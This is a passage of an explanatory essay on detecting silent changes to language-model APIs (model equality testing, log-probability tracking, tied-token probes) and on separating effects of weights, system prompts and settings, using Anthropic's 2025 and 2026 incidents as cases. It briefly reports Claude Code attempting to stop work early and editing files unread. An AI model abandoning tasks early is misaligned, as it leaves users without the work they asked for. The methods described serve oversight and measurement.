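If one model wrote everything, a mixed pair matches as often as any other and D is close to zero. Suppose pairs from the same source match in 12 positions on average and mixed pairs in 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To test whether chance could produce a 6, the investigator shuffles the answers to each prompt between the two piles a thousand times and recalculates D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D of 6 or more, the investigator rejects, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that one model wrote everything.

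The investigator therefore sets the false-alarm rate. In simulations with five open-weight models, the test detected compression and watermarking with a median power of 77.4% at ten answers per prompt, so it missed roughly a quarter of the cases. It was much weaker against the mildest compression, which stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. It was far better at detecting a swap to a different model, with 100% power for every pair except models from the same Llama family, where power was about 75%.

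Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, each of which was one company's offering of one version of Meta's Llama. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the answers from one of them differed from the original's about as much as those from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. No audit cost more than a dollar. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed an optimisation that changes the distribution of answers.

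For models such as Claude and GPT, outsiders have no published weights to use as the reference. They can only compare the API's current answers with answers someone saved before the complaint.

Gao and colleagues also trained a Llama model on computer code and tested it on continuing passages from Wikipedia. The test still detected the training more often than not, after only 42 training steps. This sensitivity is useful for detecting any change to a model, but it is a drawback for finding out whether two traits are coupled. If a provider trained a model on spreadsheets, the test might detect a difference in its responses to prompts about grief even if the model had not become any colder.

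### Watching the first token

Model equality testing is cheap to run once but expensive to run every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, at GPT-4.1 prices, checking one endpoint hourly for a year would cost $146 with model equality testing, $332 with 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark, and $0.14 with the paper's own method.

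It saves money by using numbers that most users never see. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few next-token probabilities along with the answer. The investigator sends a single letter, "x", and asks for one token of output with its log probabilities. Because rounding and server load make these numbers fluctuate, one reading isn't enough. The investigator repeats the request, averages the log probability of each token, and does the same at a later date. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

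S = (1/n) · Σ |ā_i(earlier) − ā_i(later)|,

where n is the number of different tokens seen and ā_i is the average for token i. The null hypothesis is that both sets of readings come from the same distribution, and the investigator again tests it by shuffling. A single letter is enough because fine-tuning or compression usually alters weights throughout the model, and this shifts the probabilities even for a prompt unrelated to the change.

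To measure the errors, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 slightly altered copies of five small models, some with only a single step of extra training. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher reading when the model has changed than when it hasn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, the algebra questions 0.878 and model equality testing 0.670. The low score for model equality testing doesn't contradict the earlier result, since many of these alterations were much smaller than compressing a model to four bits. All the methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and changes the model much less per step.

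Chauvin and colleagues then followed 189 real endpoints from ten providers for more than four months, taking a reading every hour. Hourly tests at the 5% level would raise about 438 false alarms a year on a single unchanged endpoint, so they used a much stricter rule. They compared each day's 24 readings with the previous day's and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and more than twelve standard deviations above its recent average.

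Under this rule, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four were on open-weight models, where users have most reason to expect stability because the published file doesn't change. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The changes remain suspected because nobody outside the companies could check them. Lambda and Nebius, two of the hosting companies, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one change was probably harmless. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the software split text into tokens.

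The main limitation is access. Only 23% of the endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Providers can also unintentionally block one-token requests, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes the need for log probabilities by using prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, an ordinary prompt keeps producing the same token even after a small change to the weights. When two tokens are nearly tied, a small change can make the model always produce one of them.

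The investigator finds such prompts by sending random single tokens three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. Five prompts are enough. The investigator records 50 answers to each as a reference and collects three more to each at every later check. The null hypothesis is that the model hasn't changed, in which case the same tokens should still be tied. In the simplest version of the test, a token that appears in only one set of answers counts as a change. This rarely misses a broken tie but raises many false alarms when the later sample is small. With two tied tokens, three answers will all be the same a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³) even if nothing has changed. The investigator therefore averages the differences over the five prompts and waits to see whether a shift lasts.

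The method reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered copies of nine models, for $2.20 a year. The closest competitor that also needs only text, a temperature-zero version of model equality testing, reached 0.88 for $67. The method is cheaper than other tests that need only text, but log-probability tracking is cheaper still where log probabilities are available.

| Method | Null hypothesis | Access needed | Hourly checks for a year | Error rates |
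|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Same distribution of whole answers to the chosen prompts | Text, plus reference answers | $146, or $67 at temperature zero | False alarms at the chosen level; misses about 23% of compressed or watermarked models |
| Log-probability tracking | Same distribution of first-token log probabilities | Log probabilities | $0.14 | False alarms at the chosen level; AUC 0.915 on small changes |
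| Tied first tokens | Same model, so the same tokens remain tied | Text at the lowest temperature | $2.20 | AUC 0.90 on small changes; single checks raise many false alarms |

In a field trial, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. Eight endpoints changed. One changed because the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to the newer and larger Ministral-3-14B on 29 January, according to its public changelog. A customer who didn't read the changelog would have kept requesting the old name and getting a different model.

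A search of 131 endpoints found at least one usable prompt of this kind on 78% of them. Reasoning models are harder to check because their first token belongs to a chain of thought that the provider may hide. The procedure in its original form doesn't work on models that reject a custom temperature, such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

All three methods work best when a change affects every request. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (17 September 2025) describes faults that affected only some requests in August and September 2025. The company needed weeks to find them, even with full access to its own servers.

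The earliest fault was in routing. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version with a context window of one million tokens, which could take in far more text at once. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix to all platforms by 18 September.

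The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had reached a wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go to the same one. This explains why users disagreed so sharply about whether anything was wrong. If each message had independently had a 16% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 20 messages would have had a 97% chance of at least one misrouted message, and nearly everyone would have noticed the same mild trouble. Instead, some users got bad answers one after another while most got none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted during the whole period. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

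A separate fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

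At almost the same time, new code for choosing tokens exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates the model's calculations into instructions for the chips. Different steps of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could give different results for which token was most likely. In December 2024 Anthropic had added a workaround because the most likely token was sometimes dropped at temperature zero. Engineers removed it on 26 August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also hidden a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, because the fault depended on factors such as how many requests the server was handling together and whether debugging tools were on.

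Anthropic confirmed the compiler fault in Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also reversed it for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault there. Afterwards it replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient.

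Anthropic's public explanation also came out gradually. On 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on its status page, listed two bugs and said that Anthropic was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. The company has insisted throughout that it never lowers quality because of demand.

Anthropic's tests missed the faults for several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token in the middle of an answer may not change a benchmark score. Anthropic didn't continuously run its quality evaluations on the servers customers were using, where the routing fault was. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where users had noticed problems. The reports were confusing because each bug had different symptoms on different platforms. Nobody connected the surge of complaints on 29 August with that day's load-balancing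 change.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them on live systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a sceptical reply from the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks on individual pieces of code). The criticism seems fair for the compiler fault, which a direct check of the token-selection step might have caught. It applies less well to the misrouting, because each server could have passed its own tests.

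A fault that affects only part of the traffic is hard to detect because the unaffected traffic dilutes it. Suppose a bad server refuses 28% of harmless requests and a good one refuses 8%. If 0.8% of traffic reaches the bad server, the overall refusal rate rises from 8% to 8.16%, and detecting the rise would take about 455,000 answers per version by the sample-size formula used for replays. If 16% of traffic reaches it, the rate rises to 11.2%, and about 1,325 answers per version are enough. The log-probability rule would also have had trouble detecting such a fault. Even if 16% of readings had come from bad servers all day, the average would have passed the threshold of 1.0 only if those servers shifted the typical log probability by more than six units, which is about a 500-fold change in the probability itself.

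### Where the bad answers fall

For routing and serving faults, how bad answers cluster is more informative than the overall average. New weights should affect every user who has them, on every server that runs them properly. So when one account gets strange answers for an hour while another gets normal answers to the same prompts, the cause is more likely to be routing or serving than the new weights.

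An investigator can look for this by splitting a replay into many separate sessions, preferably from several accounts and at different times of day. Suppose 50 sessions each receive the same 20 prompts, and 120 of the 1,000 answers are refusals. If eight of the sessions contain seven refusals each, the other 42 average about one and a half. If the refusal rate were 12% in every session, a session would contain seven or more refusals less than 1% of the time, so eight such sessions are very hard to explain by chance. The investigator should record the time, speed and any server information for those sessions, and repeat the prompts in new ones. The requests should not all go through one session, because sticky routing might send them all to the same server.

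Complaints may also cluster by user because the provider is releasing new weights to a few accounts at a time. In that case, the difference should persist for those accounts and spread to others, whereas a server fault tends to come and go.

Refusals that cluster by topic are harder to interpret. If refusals rise only for questions about viruses or malware, a classifier may be stopping the requests or passing them to another model, but the developer could also have trained the model to refuse those topics. A stop reason or model label can distinguish these cases. An abrupt change of style mid-conversation can also help, but it is weaker evidence.

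None of the statistical tests can identify which trait changed. A positive result on the letter "x" is a reason to replay prompts about warmth or refusals, and to avoid treating answers from before and after the date of the detected change as coming from one model. A new chip or new server software can produce the same signal, so the result does not establish that anyone retrained the model.

A negative result applies only to the route the investigator tested. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues recall that xAI's assistant Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt on three occasions in 2025. A test of the developer API would not have detected instructions that only X added. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about Claude in 2026 to three changes in Claude Code and related products, none of which affected the API. Tests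 of the API could have found nothing wrong all month even though the users' complaints were justified.

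## Separating the weights from the instructions and settings around them

Developers often change a model's weights and its system prompt on the same day, so users experience a single update. Comparing the product before and after that day measures both changes together. To separate them, an investigator can also test the old weights with the new prompt and the new weights with the old prompt, two combinations that users may never have had.

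### Crossing the weights with the prompt

Suppose the investigator sends the same harmless requests to all four combinations and gets these refusal rates:

| | Old system prompt | New system prompt | Effect of the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 10% | 18% | +8 points |
| New weights | 11% | 20% | +9 points |
| Effect of the new weights | +1 point | +2 points | |

Users switched from the old weights and prompt to the new ones together, and saw refusals double from 10% to 20%. The new prompt added 8 points with the old weights and 9 with the new, an average of 8.5. The new weights added 1 point with the old prompt and 2 with the new, an average of 1.5. The averages add up to the full 10 points. The difference between 8 and 9 is the interaction, an extra point of refusals that appears only when the new weights and new prompt run together.

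In this example, restoring the old prompt would remove nine of the ten points. Coupling could account for at most one or two points, because the effect of the weights also includes drift and any direct training on refusals.

The averages can mislead when the interaction is large. If the four rates were 10%, 10%, 10% and 20%, each change would have an average effect of 5 points, although neither had any effect alone. The investigator should therefore publish all four rates.

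Whether an interaction exists can also depend on the scale used to measure the effect. In the main example, the new prompt multiplies refusals by 1.80 with the old weights and by 1.82 with the new weights. On a multiplicative scale there is almost no interaction, so the extra point is poor evidence that training made the model more responsive to the prompt.

Small effects also need many answers. With n independent answers for each combination and refusal rates p₁ to p₄, the standard errors are

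SE(interaction) = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n) and SE(average effect) = ½ · SE(interaction).

With 1,000 answers per combination, the standard error is 2.2 points for the interaction and 1.1 for the average effects. The prompt effect of 8.5 points is clear, but chance could easily produce a weights effect of 1.5. Detecting that weights effect with 80% power takes about 4,300 answers per combination, and detecting the interaction takes about 39,000. Sending the same requests to all four combinations reduces the number of answers needed, as it does in a simple replay.

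### Keeping everything else the same

The comparison works only if the weights and the prompt are the only things that differ. Reasoning effort is easy to get wrong. Claude Code added an effort level called "xhigh" for Claude Opus 4.7 when Anthropic released the model on 16 April 2026. According to Claude Code's changelog, other models fall back to "high". Someone who chose "xhigh" for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 would therefore be comparing them at different levels. Requesting "high" for both avoids this.

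Two models may think for different lengths of time at the same setting. Opus 4.6 introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model adjusts how much it reasons for each task. The investigator should leave a drop in thinking at the same setting in the comparison, since it is an effect of the new weights, but should correct for any drop caused by the app lowering the setting, which is a product change.

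Memory can also change at the same time as the model. Anthropic (2026) lists automatic memory in the release notes for 5 February 2026, the day Claude Code got Opus 4.6. Someone who compared their January and February sessions would be comparing an older model without automatic memory to a newer one with it. In a test, the investigator can switch memory off or supply the same saved facts every time.

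The conversation history, including the model's own reasoning, must also match. Claude Code normally keeps earlier reasoning in the history so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. But the files it saves on a user's computer contain only a summary of that reasoning, according to McCanna. A replay built from those files therefore lacks information that the model had in the original session. Both versions lose this information, but the loss may affect one more than the other.

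There are 32 combinations of weights, prompt, effort, tools and memory to test, even with only two values for each. Testers can start with fewer by treating the prompt, effort, tools and memory as one package, old or new, and splitting it up only if the package makes a difference.

### Recovering the old settings

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its chat apps, so an outsider can paste an old one into an API request. For other products, release notes date many of the changes, and the client's version number shows which changes a user had. Anthropic delivered its April 2026 fixes to Claude Code in numbered releases, which suggests that installing an older version can restore at least part of the old prompt and handling of history.

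A log of the actual requests shows the prompt, effort level, tools and history that the client sent. Claude Code has had a setting for logging full requests and responses since version 2.1.111, released on 16 April 2026, but it only helps if someone turned it on before the complaint. The log also doesn't include anything the provider adds after the request arrives. At the least, testers should record the model, the coding tool and its version, and the effort level, which Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a test of code quality, lists for each run.

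If the old prompt is gone, the investigator can still run both sets of weights under the new prompt. In the example, the old weights refuse 18% of requests and the new weights refuse 20%. If answers saved before the update show a refusal rate of 10% on the same requests, training accounts for two points of the rise under the new prompt. The other eight came from the change of prompt or from something else that changed. Without the old prompt, the investigator can't tell which line was responsible.

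If both prompts are missing, the investigator can compare the old and new weights under several plausible prompts and with no prompt. If the effect is only one or two points in every case, a large effect under the missing prompts is unlikely. If it ranges from zero to nine points, the cause remains uncertain. If the provider has also retired the old weights, the investigator can use saved answers to show that the product changed, but not which part of it changed.

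### Removing prompt lines one at a time

If the prompt matters, the next step is to find the line responsible. In an ablation, the investigator deletes one line, reruns the test, restores the line, and repeats this for each line. This works if each line has a separate effect.

Deleting lines from a prompt one at a time can mislead when the lines interact. Suppose a new prompt contains "Be cautious with medical topics" and "When in doubt, decline", and either line alone raises refusals from 10% to 18%. Deleting just one of them changes nothing because the other still has its effect, so both look harmless. If refusals instead rise only when both lines are present, deleting either one brings the rate back to 10%, and each line seems to cause the entire eight-point increase.

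To tell whether either of two changed lines is enough to cause the effect or both are needed, the investigator deletes lines from the new prompt one at a time and also adds them one at a time to the old one. If either line is enough, the effect remains when one is deleted and appears when either is added. If both are needed, deleting either one removes the effect, and adding only one doesn't produce it. These tests can still miss combinations of three or more lines, and testing every pair among 20 changed lines takes 190 extra runs. Deleting lines in groups is a reasonable compromise.

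Testing many lines of the instructions produces false positives, just as testing many traits does, so any line that seems to cause the complaint needs a second test on new requests.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, many Claude Code users complained that Claude had got worse. On 23 April, Anthropic attributed the complaints to three product changes. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were justified but that the models had not caused the problems.

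The first change, on 4 March, lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. High had been the default for Opus 4.6 since its launch in Claude Code in February, and Anthropic had advised people to choose medium if the model was overthinking. For some users, it thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort had made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. A message in the program explained the change, and Anthropic later added reminders, but most users kept the medium default.

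According to Anthropic's account, it reversed this change on 7 April. The changelog shows that the reversal that day covered only people using API keys, third-party cloud platforms, or Team and Enterprise plans. *Claude Code Digest* (2026), written the next day, describes the same split, with medium effort still the default for Pro and Max, the flat-rate plans for individuals. Pro and Max subscribers using Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 went back to high effort in the week of 20 April, with version 2.1.117, according to Anthropic's *Week 17* (2026). Many paying users therefore had the lower setting for about two weeks longer than the official account implies.

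The second change introduced a bug in how Claude Code handled history. Providers cache recently used prompts to make the next request cheaper, but drop them after a period of inactivity. Anthropic wanted to reduce the cost of resuming a session idle for more than an hour, so on 26 March it released code to delete the model's older reasoning once, when the user returned. But the code deleted it on every later turn as well. Only the latest block of reasoning remained, and if the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. Claude gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it repeat itself and make strange tool choices. Because the deletions also made requests miss the cache, Anthropic believes they explain separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

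The third change was a new instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic told it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. After weeks of testing found no problem, the instruction went out with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. It also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop with the instruction in place. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

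This last test was in effect a crossed design, since it ran two models with and without the line. The drop was 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so on this evaluation the harm did not depend on the new weights. But Anthropic didn't publish the number of tasks or a margin of error. It also said the line had caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, and testing single lines can't show how much those changes contributed.

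### Why three changes looked like one decline

The three changes overlapped, and each affected different people.

| Dates in 2026 | What was wrong | Who had the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Medium effort | Users who kept the new default |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium effort; lost reasoning | The same users; anyone returning to an idle session |
| 7–10 April | Medium effort; lost reasoning | Pro and Max subscribers on the default; anyone returning to an idle session |
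| 11–15 April | Medium effort | Pro and Max subscribers on the default |
| 16–20 April | Medium effort; length limits | Pro and Max subscribers still using the 4.6 models; users of all three models |

A Max subscriber who kept the defaults and stayed with Opus 4.6 had at least one of these problems every day for nearly seven weeks. An Enterprise user who started a new session for each task might have noticed a recovery on 7 April and another decline on 16 April. When both posted on the same forum, their reports looked like one inconsistent decline that began in early March. Because no single date separated good answers from bad for everyone, comparing average complaints before and after any date would have mixed users who had a problem with users who didn't.

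Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations had detected worse performance at lower effort, but the company had judged the difference acceptable. The evaluations missed the history bug because it appeared only after an hour of inactivity, which an ordinary benchmark never includes. Employees also used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Two unrelated experiments, one on the server and one in how the program displays reasoning, made the bug harder to reproduce. The display experiment hid it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public build. Finding the cause took more than a week.

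Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but Willison had 11 of them open when he wrote about the incident and estimated that he spends more time in such sessions than in new ones. Testing on recorded sessions, with their pauses intact, would have been better than adding more benchmark questions.

Outside trackers had too little data to detect the smallest effect. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that runs 50 programming tasks a day directly in Claude Code, so it tests the product layer as well as the weights. A change must reach about 13.8 points to be statistically significant with 50 tasks, or about 2.3 points with 1,400. The length limit was in force for four days, long enough for the tracker to run about 200 tasks and detect a change of six or seven points. Detecting a three-point drop would have taken more than 800 tasks.

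Since the incident, Anthropic has promised to test every change to Claude Code's prompt on each model separately, release risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version.

### What one user's logs could establish

Users presented detailed evidence of their own three weeks before Anthropic published its explanation. On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed issue 42796 on Claude Code's GitHub page. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports her view that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Ben Vanik analysed the data, according to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026).

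The full analysis, Vanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from four programming projects between 30 January and 1 April. A tool call is an action in which Claude reads or edits a file or runs a command. Claude wrote the report from Vanik's data.

| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
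|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file Claude hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

These are counts of recorded actions, so they don't depend on anyone's memory of how good Claude used to be. They show that Claude worked differently in these projects in March than in early February, and edited many more files without looking at them first. This is strong evidence that the user hadn't merely become harder to please.

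The report's explanation is much weaker. It blames a reduction in thinking and points out that the decline coincided with Claude's reasoning disappearing from the logs. Reasoning was missing from 1.5% of reasoning blocks on 5 March and from all of them by 12 March. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that the setting responsible only hides the reasoning and doesn't reduce it. Claude may have seen empty entries in the logs and concluded that there had been no thinking.

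The report's better argument is that thinking had already become shorter before it was hidden. Each block of reasoning carries a signature, a code whose length correlates with the length of the visible text (0.97 in 7,146 cases). The report uses the signatures to estimate that the median block fell from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February. Cherny didn't dispute the drop and named two changes that would have contributed, adaptive thinking on 9 February and medium effort on 3 March. The second came too late to explain a drop in February, so adaptive thinking is the more likely cause of the two. Anthropic's later account doesn't include adaptive thinking among the causes.

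The logs aren't enough to settle this because too much else changed in the same weeks. They begin six days before the release of Opus 4.6, so the "good" period probably mixes two models. On 4 February, Anthropic rewrote the system prompt to make Claude read and edit files with its dedicated tools instead of general commands that do the same job. That could have changed the number of reads per edit even if Claude worked just as carefully. The number of reads per edit was also unstable from the start, falling from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 in the following week, a larger fall than any later one.

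Vanik's work changed too. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March he increased that to five to ten or more, across ten projects. The percentages in the report imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and 14,900 in the third, so the baseline is small and comes from different work. Claude had also deleted the logs from most of January, which Vanik remembered as the best month.

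Some of the report's most striking numbers can't be used to compare one period with another. The report says that a script for catching Claude's attempts to stop early was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. But Vanik wrote the script in response to that behaviour, adding phrases as incidents occurred, so the zero doesn't measure how often Claude tried to stop in February. The report also finds 80 times as many API requests in March as in February, but the February count is almost certainly incomplete. It shows only 1,498 requests for 5,608 user prompts, although a prompt normally needs at least one request.

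Vanik could have separated several of these causes by restoring some projects to their state in early February and giving Claude the same tasks at medium and high effort, each with adaptive thinking on and off. Cherny's reply gave the settings for both. One commenter under the reply made a cruder comparison. He hadn't known about the new default until his results suddenly got worse, and after he raised the effort to its maximum, he had no more terrible sessions. This suggests that effort mattered for him, but he changed the setting only once, so something else may have improved at the same time.

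### When the changes can't be separated

A new model and a new prompt often arrive together because models respond differently to the same instructions, so Anthropic adjusts Claude Code before each release. Tech Dev Notes records that Claude Sonnet 5 arrived with new instructions on code review, design, effort and token budgets. Anthropic's notes for the week of 16 April (2026) and its later account of the incident show that on that day a Max subscriber could have received Opus 4.7 as the new default model, xhigh as its default effort and the new length limit all at once.

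The crossed design can separate such a bundle, but the mixed combinations may be artificial. An instruction written to restrain a talkative new model could make its quieter predecessor too brief to be useful. That would be a real interaction between model and instruction, but no user would encounter it if the developer gave the instruction only to the new model. Anthropic adopted that policy for model-specific changes in April.

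Experiments on a few users are harder to handle because an investigator may not know that one is running. Fortune reports that one Anthropic change that spring was a test on about 2% of new sign-ups. If an experiment of that size altered the system prompt, there would be only about a 10% chance that any of five randomly chosen test accounts were in it, so the investigator would probably miss a real problem. It is better to ask the users who complained for logs of their own requests. Since 6 November 2026, Claude Code has had a setting that makes it ignore the remote switches Anthropic can use to turn features on and off. If an affected user's problem disappears with that setting on, one of the switches is a likely cause.

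Defaults can also differ openly between accounts. In March 2026, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a default context window of one million tokens on the Max, Team and Enterprise plans, but not on Pro. When Opus 5 arrived in July, it had the large window on Anthropic's own API, but Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud customers had to select a separate variant to get it, according to Anthropic's release notes for that week (2026). In November, Claude Code moved Pro and Max users who had chosen Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 immediately, but Team and Enterprise users only after their organisation allowed it. Two people with the same version of Claude Code could therefore be using different models on the same day, so the investigator needs the model name and effort level from each person's requests.

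## Testing whether an unrelated trait moved with the fix

If the crossed design shows that the new weights give colder answers than the old ones under both system prompts, then training lowered the model's warmth. The cause could be coupling, direct training on warmth, or drift. To tell these apart, an investigator has to measure traits that the complaint doesn't mention and, with the developer's access, train unreleased models.

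### Choosing the traits

The investigator lists the traits before scoring any answers. When users complain of coldness after a fix for flattery, the list might include sycophancy, warmth, refusals, strict rule-following, interest in aesthetics and concern for animals. The last three are controls, included because nobody has complained about them. If warmth falls by half a standard deviation and the controls don't change, something has affected warmth in particular. If the controls all move about as far as warmth, drift is more likely.

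It is hard to guess which traits are unrelated. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, induced one trait at a time in language models and measured what happened to 23 others. They also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast the effects of fine-tuning. Its best forecasts had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with the results, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance. Concern for animals rose and fell with agreeableness and caring about the user, so it would be a poor comparison trait for a complaint about warmth. Using several comparison traits reduces the effect of one bad choice.

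Each trait needs its own result, because an average can hide a change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned small open-weight models on subtly harmful medical advice. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven traits did not move, although two of the seven clearly did. Kaplan then retested those two with new questions. One was the model's tendency to turn down resources it didn't need, which had fallen by about 18 percentage points in the first run but fell by 12 in the retest. Some shrinkage is normal when a researcher picks a trait because it moved a lot, so an investigator who finds an unexpected change in one of 20 traits should repeat the test with new questions.

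### Keeping the measurements apart

Two traits can seem to move together because the tests for them overlap. If every warmth prompt has a user showing off a poem, a model that stops flattering will praise the poems less, and a judge may score it as less warm. The warmth prompts should therefore include situations with nothing to flatter, such as a user describing a bereavement.

The scoring rules can overlap too. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people rate chatbots in recorded conversations and arrived at eight questions in three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In both of their main samples, of nearly 300 people each, the excitement score correlated at 0.45 with how empathetic people found the chatbot. The correlations for obsequiousness, which covers excessive flattery and eagerness to please, were 0.09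 and −0.06. If an update made a model less enthusiastic, it would score as less sycophantic on the whole scale, and users would probably also find it less empathetic. The obsequiousness questions are a safer measure of flattery when warmth is the other trait.

Even with a separate rule for each trait, a judge who likes an answer may score it higher on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested for this in essay marking and found that, after adjusting for the essays' overall quality, each model's scores for different qualities of the same essay were still correlated, by 0.26 on average and from 0.15 to 0.49 depending on the model. Trained human markers were not reliably better, and some had a stronger halo than any of the models on the same essays. To limit the halo effect, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges score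 one criterion at a time. An investigator can do the same by sending each answer to the judge once per trait, with only that trait's rule.

Reference answers, which show the judge or the trained model what a high or low score looks like, need a similar check. For sycophancy, "Your plan is brilliant!" and "This won't work" differ in both flattery and warmth. A better pair begins both answers with "I can see how much work you've put into this" and changes only the verdict. Hunter and colleagues checked for such overlap by scoring every reference answer on every other trait's scoring rule. They removed questions whose high and low answers differed too much on more than one unintended trait, then had a model rewrite them or write new ones. A question could therefore stay in the test if its answers differed too much on only one unintended trait, so an investigator interested in a single pair,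 such as sycophancy and warmth, needs a stricter rule for that pair.

Psychologists also check whether two traits are distinct by measuring each in more than one way. If warmth and sycophancy are distinct, two measures of warmth should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a measure of sycophancy. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) applies this kind of check to two personality questionnaires. With only 25 models, however, two unrelated traits could easily show a correlation of 0.4 or −0.4 by chance. As the paper's title indicates, models' self-reports also differ from their behavior, so an investigator should score ordinary answers instead of asking the model how warm it is.

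### Why two releases are not enough

Even if the measures are sound, a drop in both sycophancy and warmth between two released versions is weak evidence of coupling, because other changes in the release may have lowered warmth.

The developer may also have trained both traits with a single reward. For example, human raters might compare pairs of answers, and the developer might train the model towards the ones they prefer. If the raters favour short, direct answers, the model will learn to give fewer compliments and less sympathy, without either change causing the other. The developer might have lowered flattery alone by giving the raters different instructions.

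Drift alone can change an unrelated trait substantially. Kaplan trained Llama 3.1 8B on correct medical advice, with nothing about refusing in the training data, and the model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points. The rate for Qwen3.5-9B, with its reasoning switched off, fell by 31 points. These figures are rough because the test had only 35 questions.

Such changes can fluctuate during training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked models' preferences for particular animals as the models trained on data that was not meant to convey any preference. Some preferences grew, others shrank, and some jumped before returning to where they started. Preferences that were stronger at the start tended to fluctuate more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. A developer who checks a trait only once, at the end of training,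 could therefore be measuring a temporary jump.

### Four comparisons that strengthen the case

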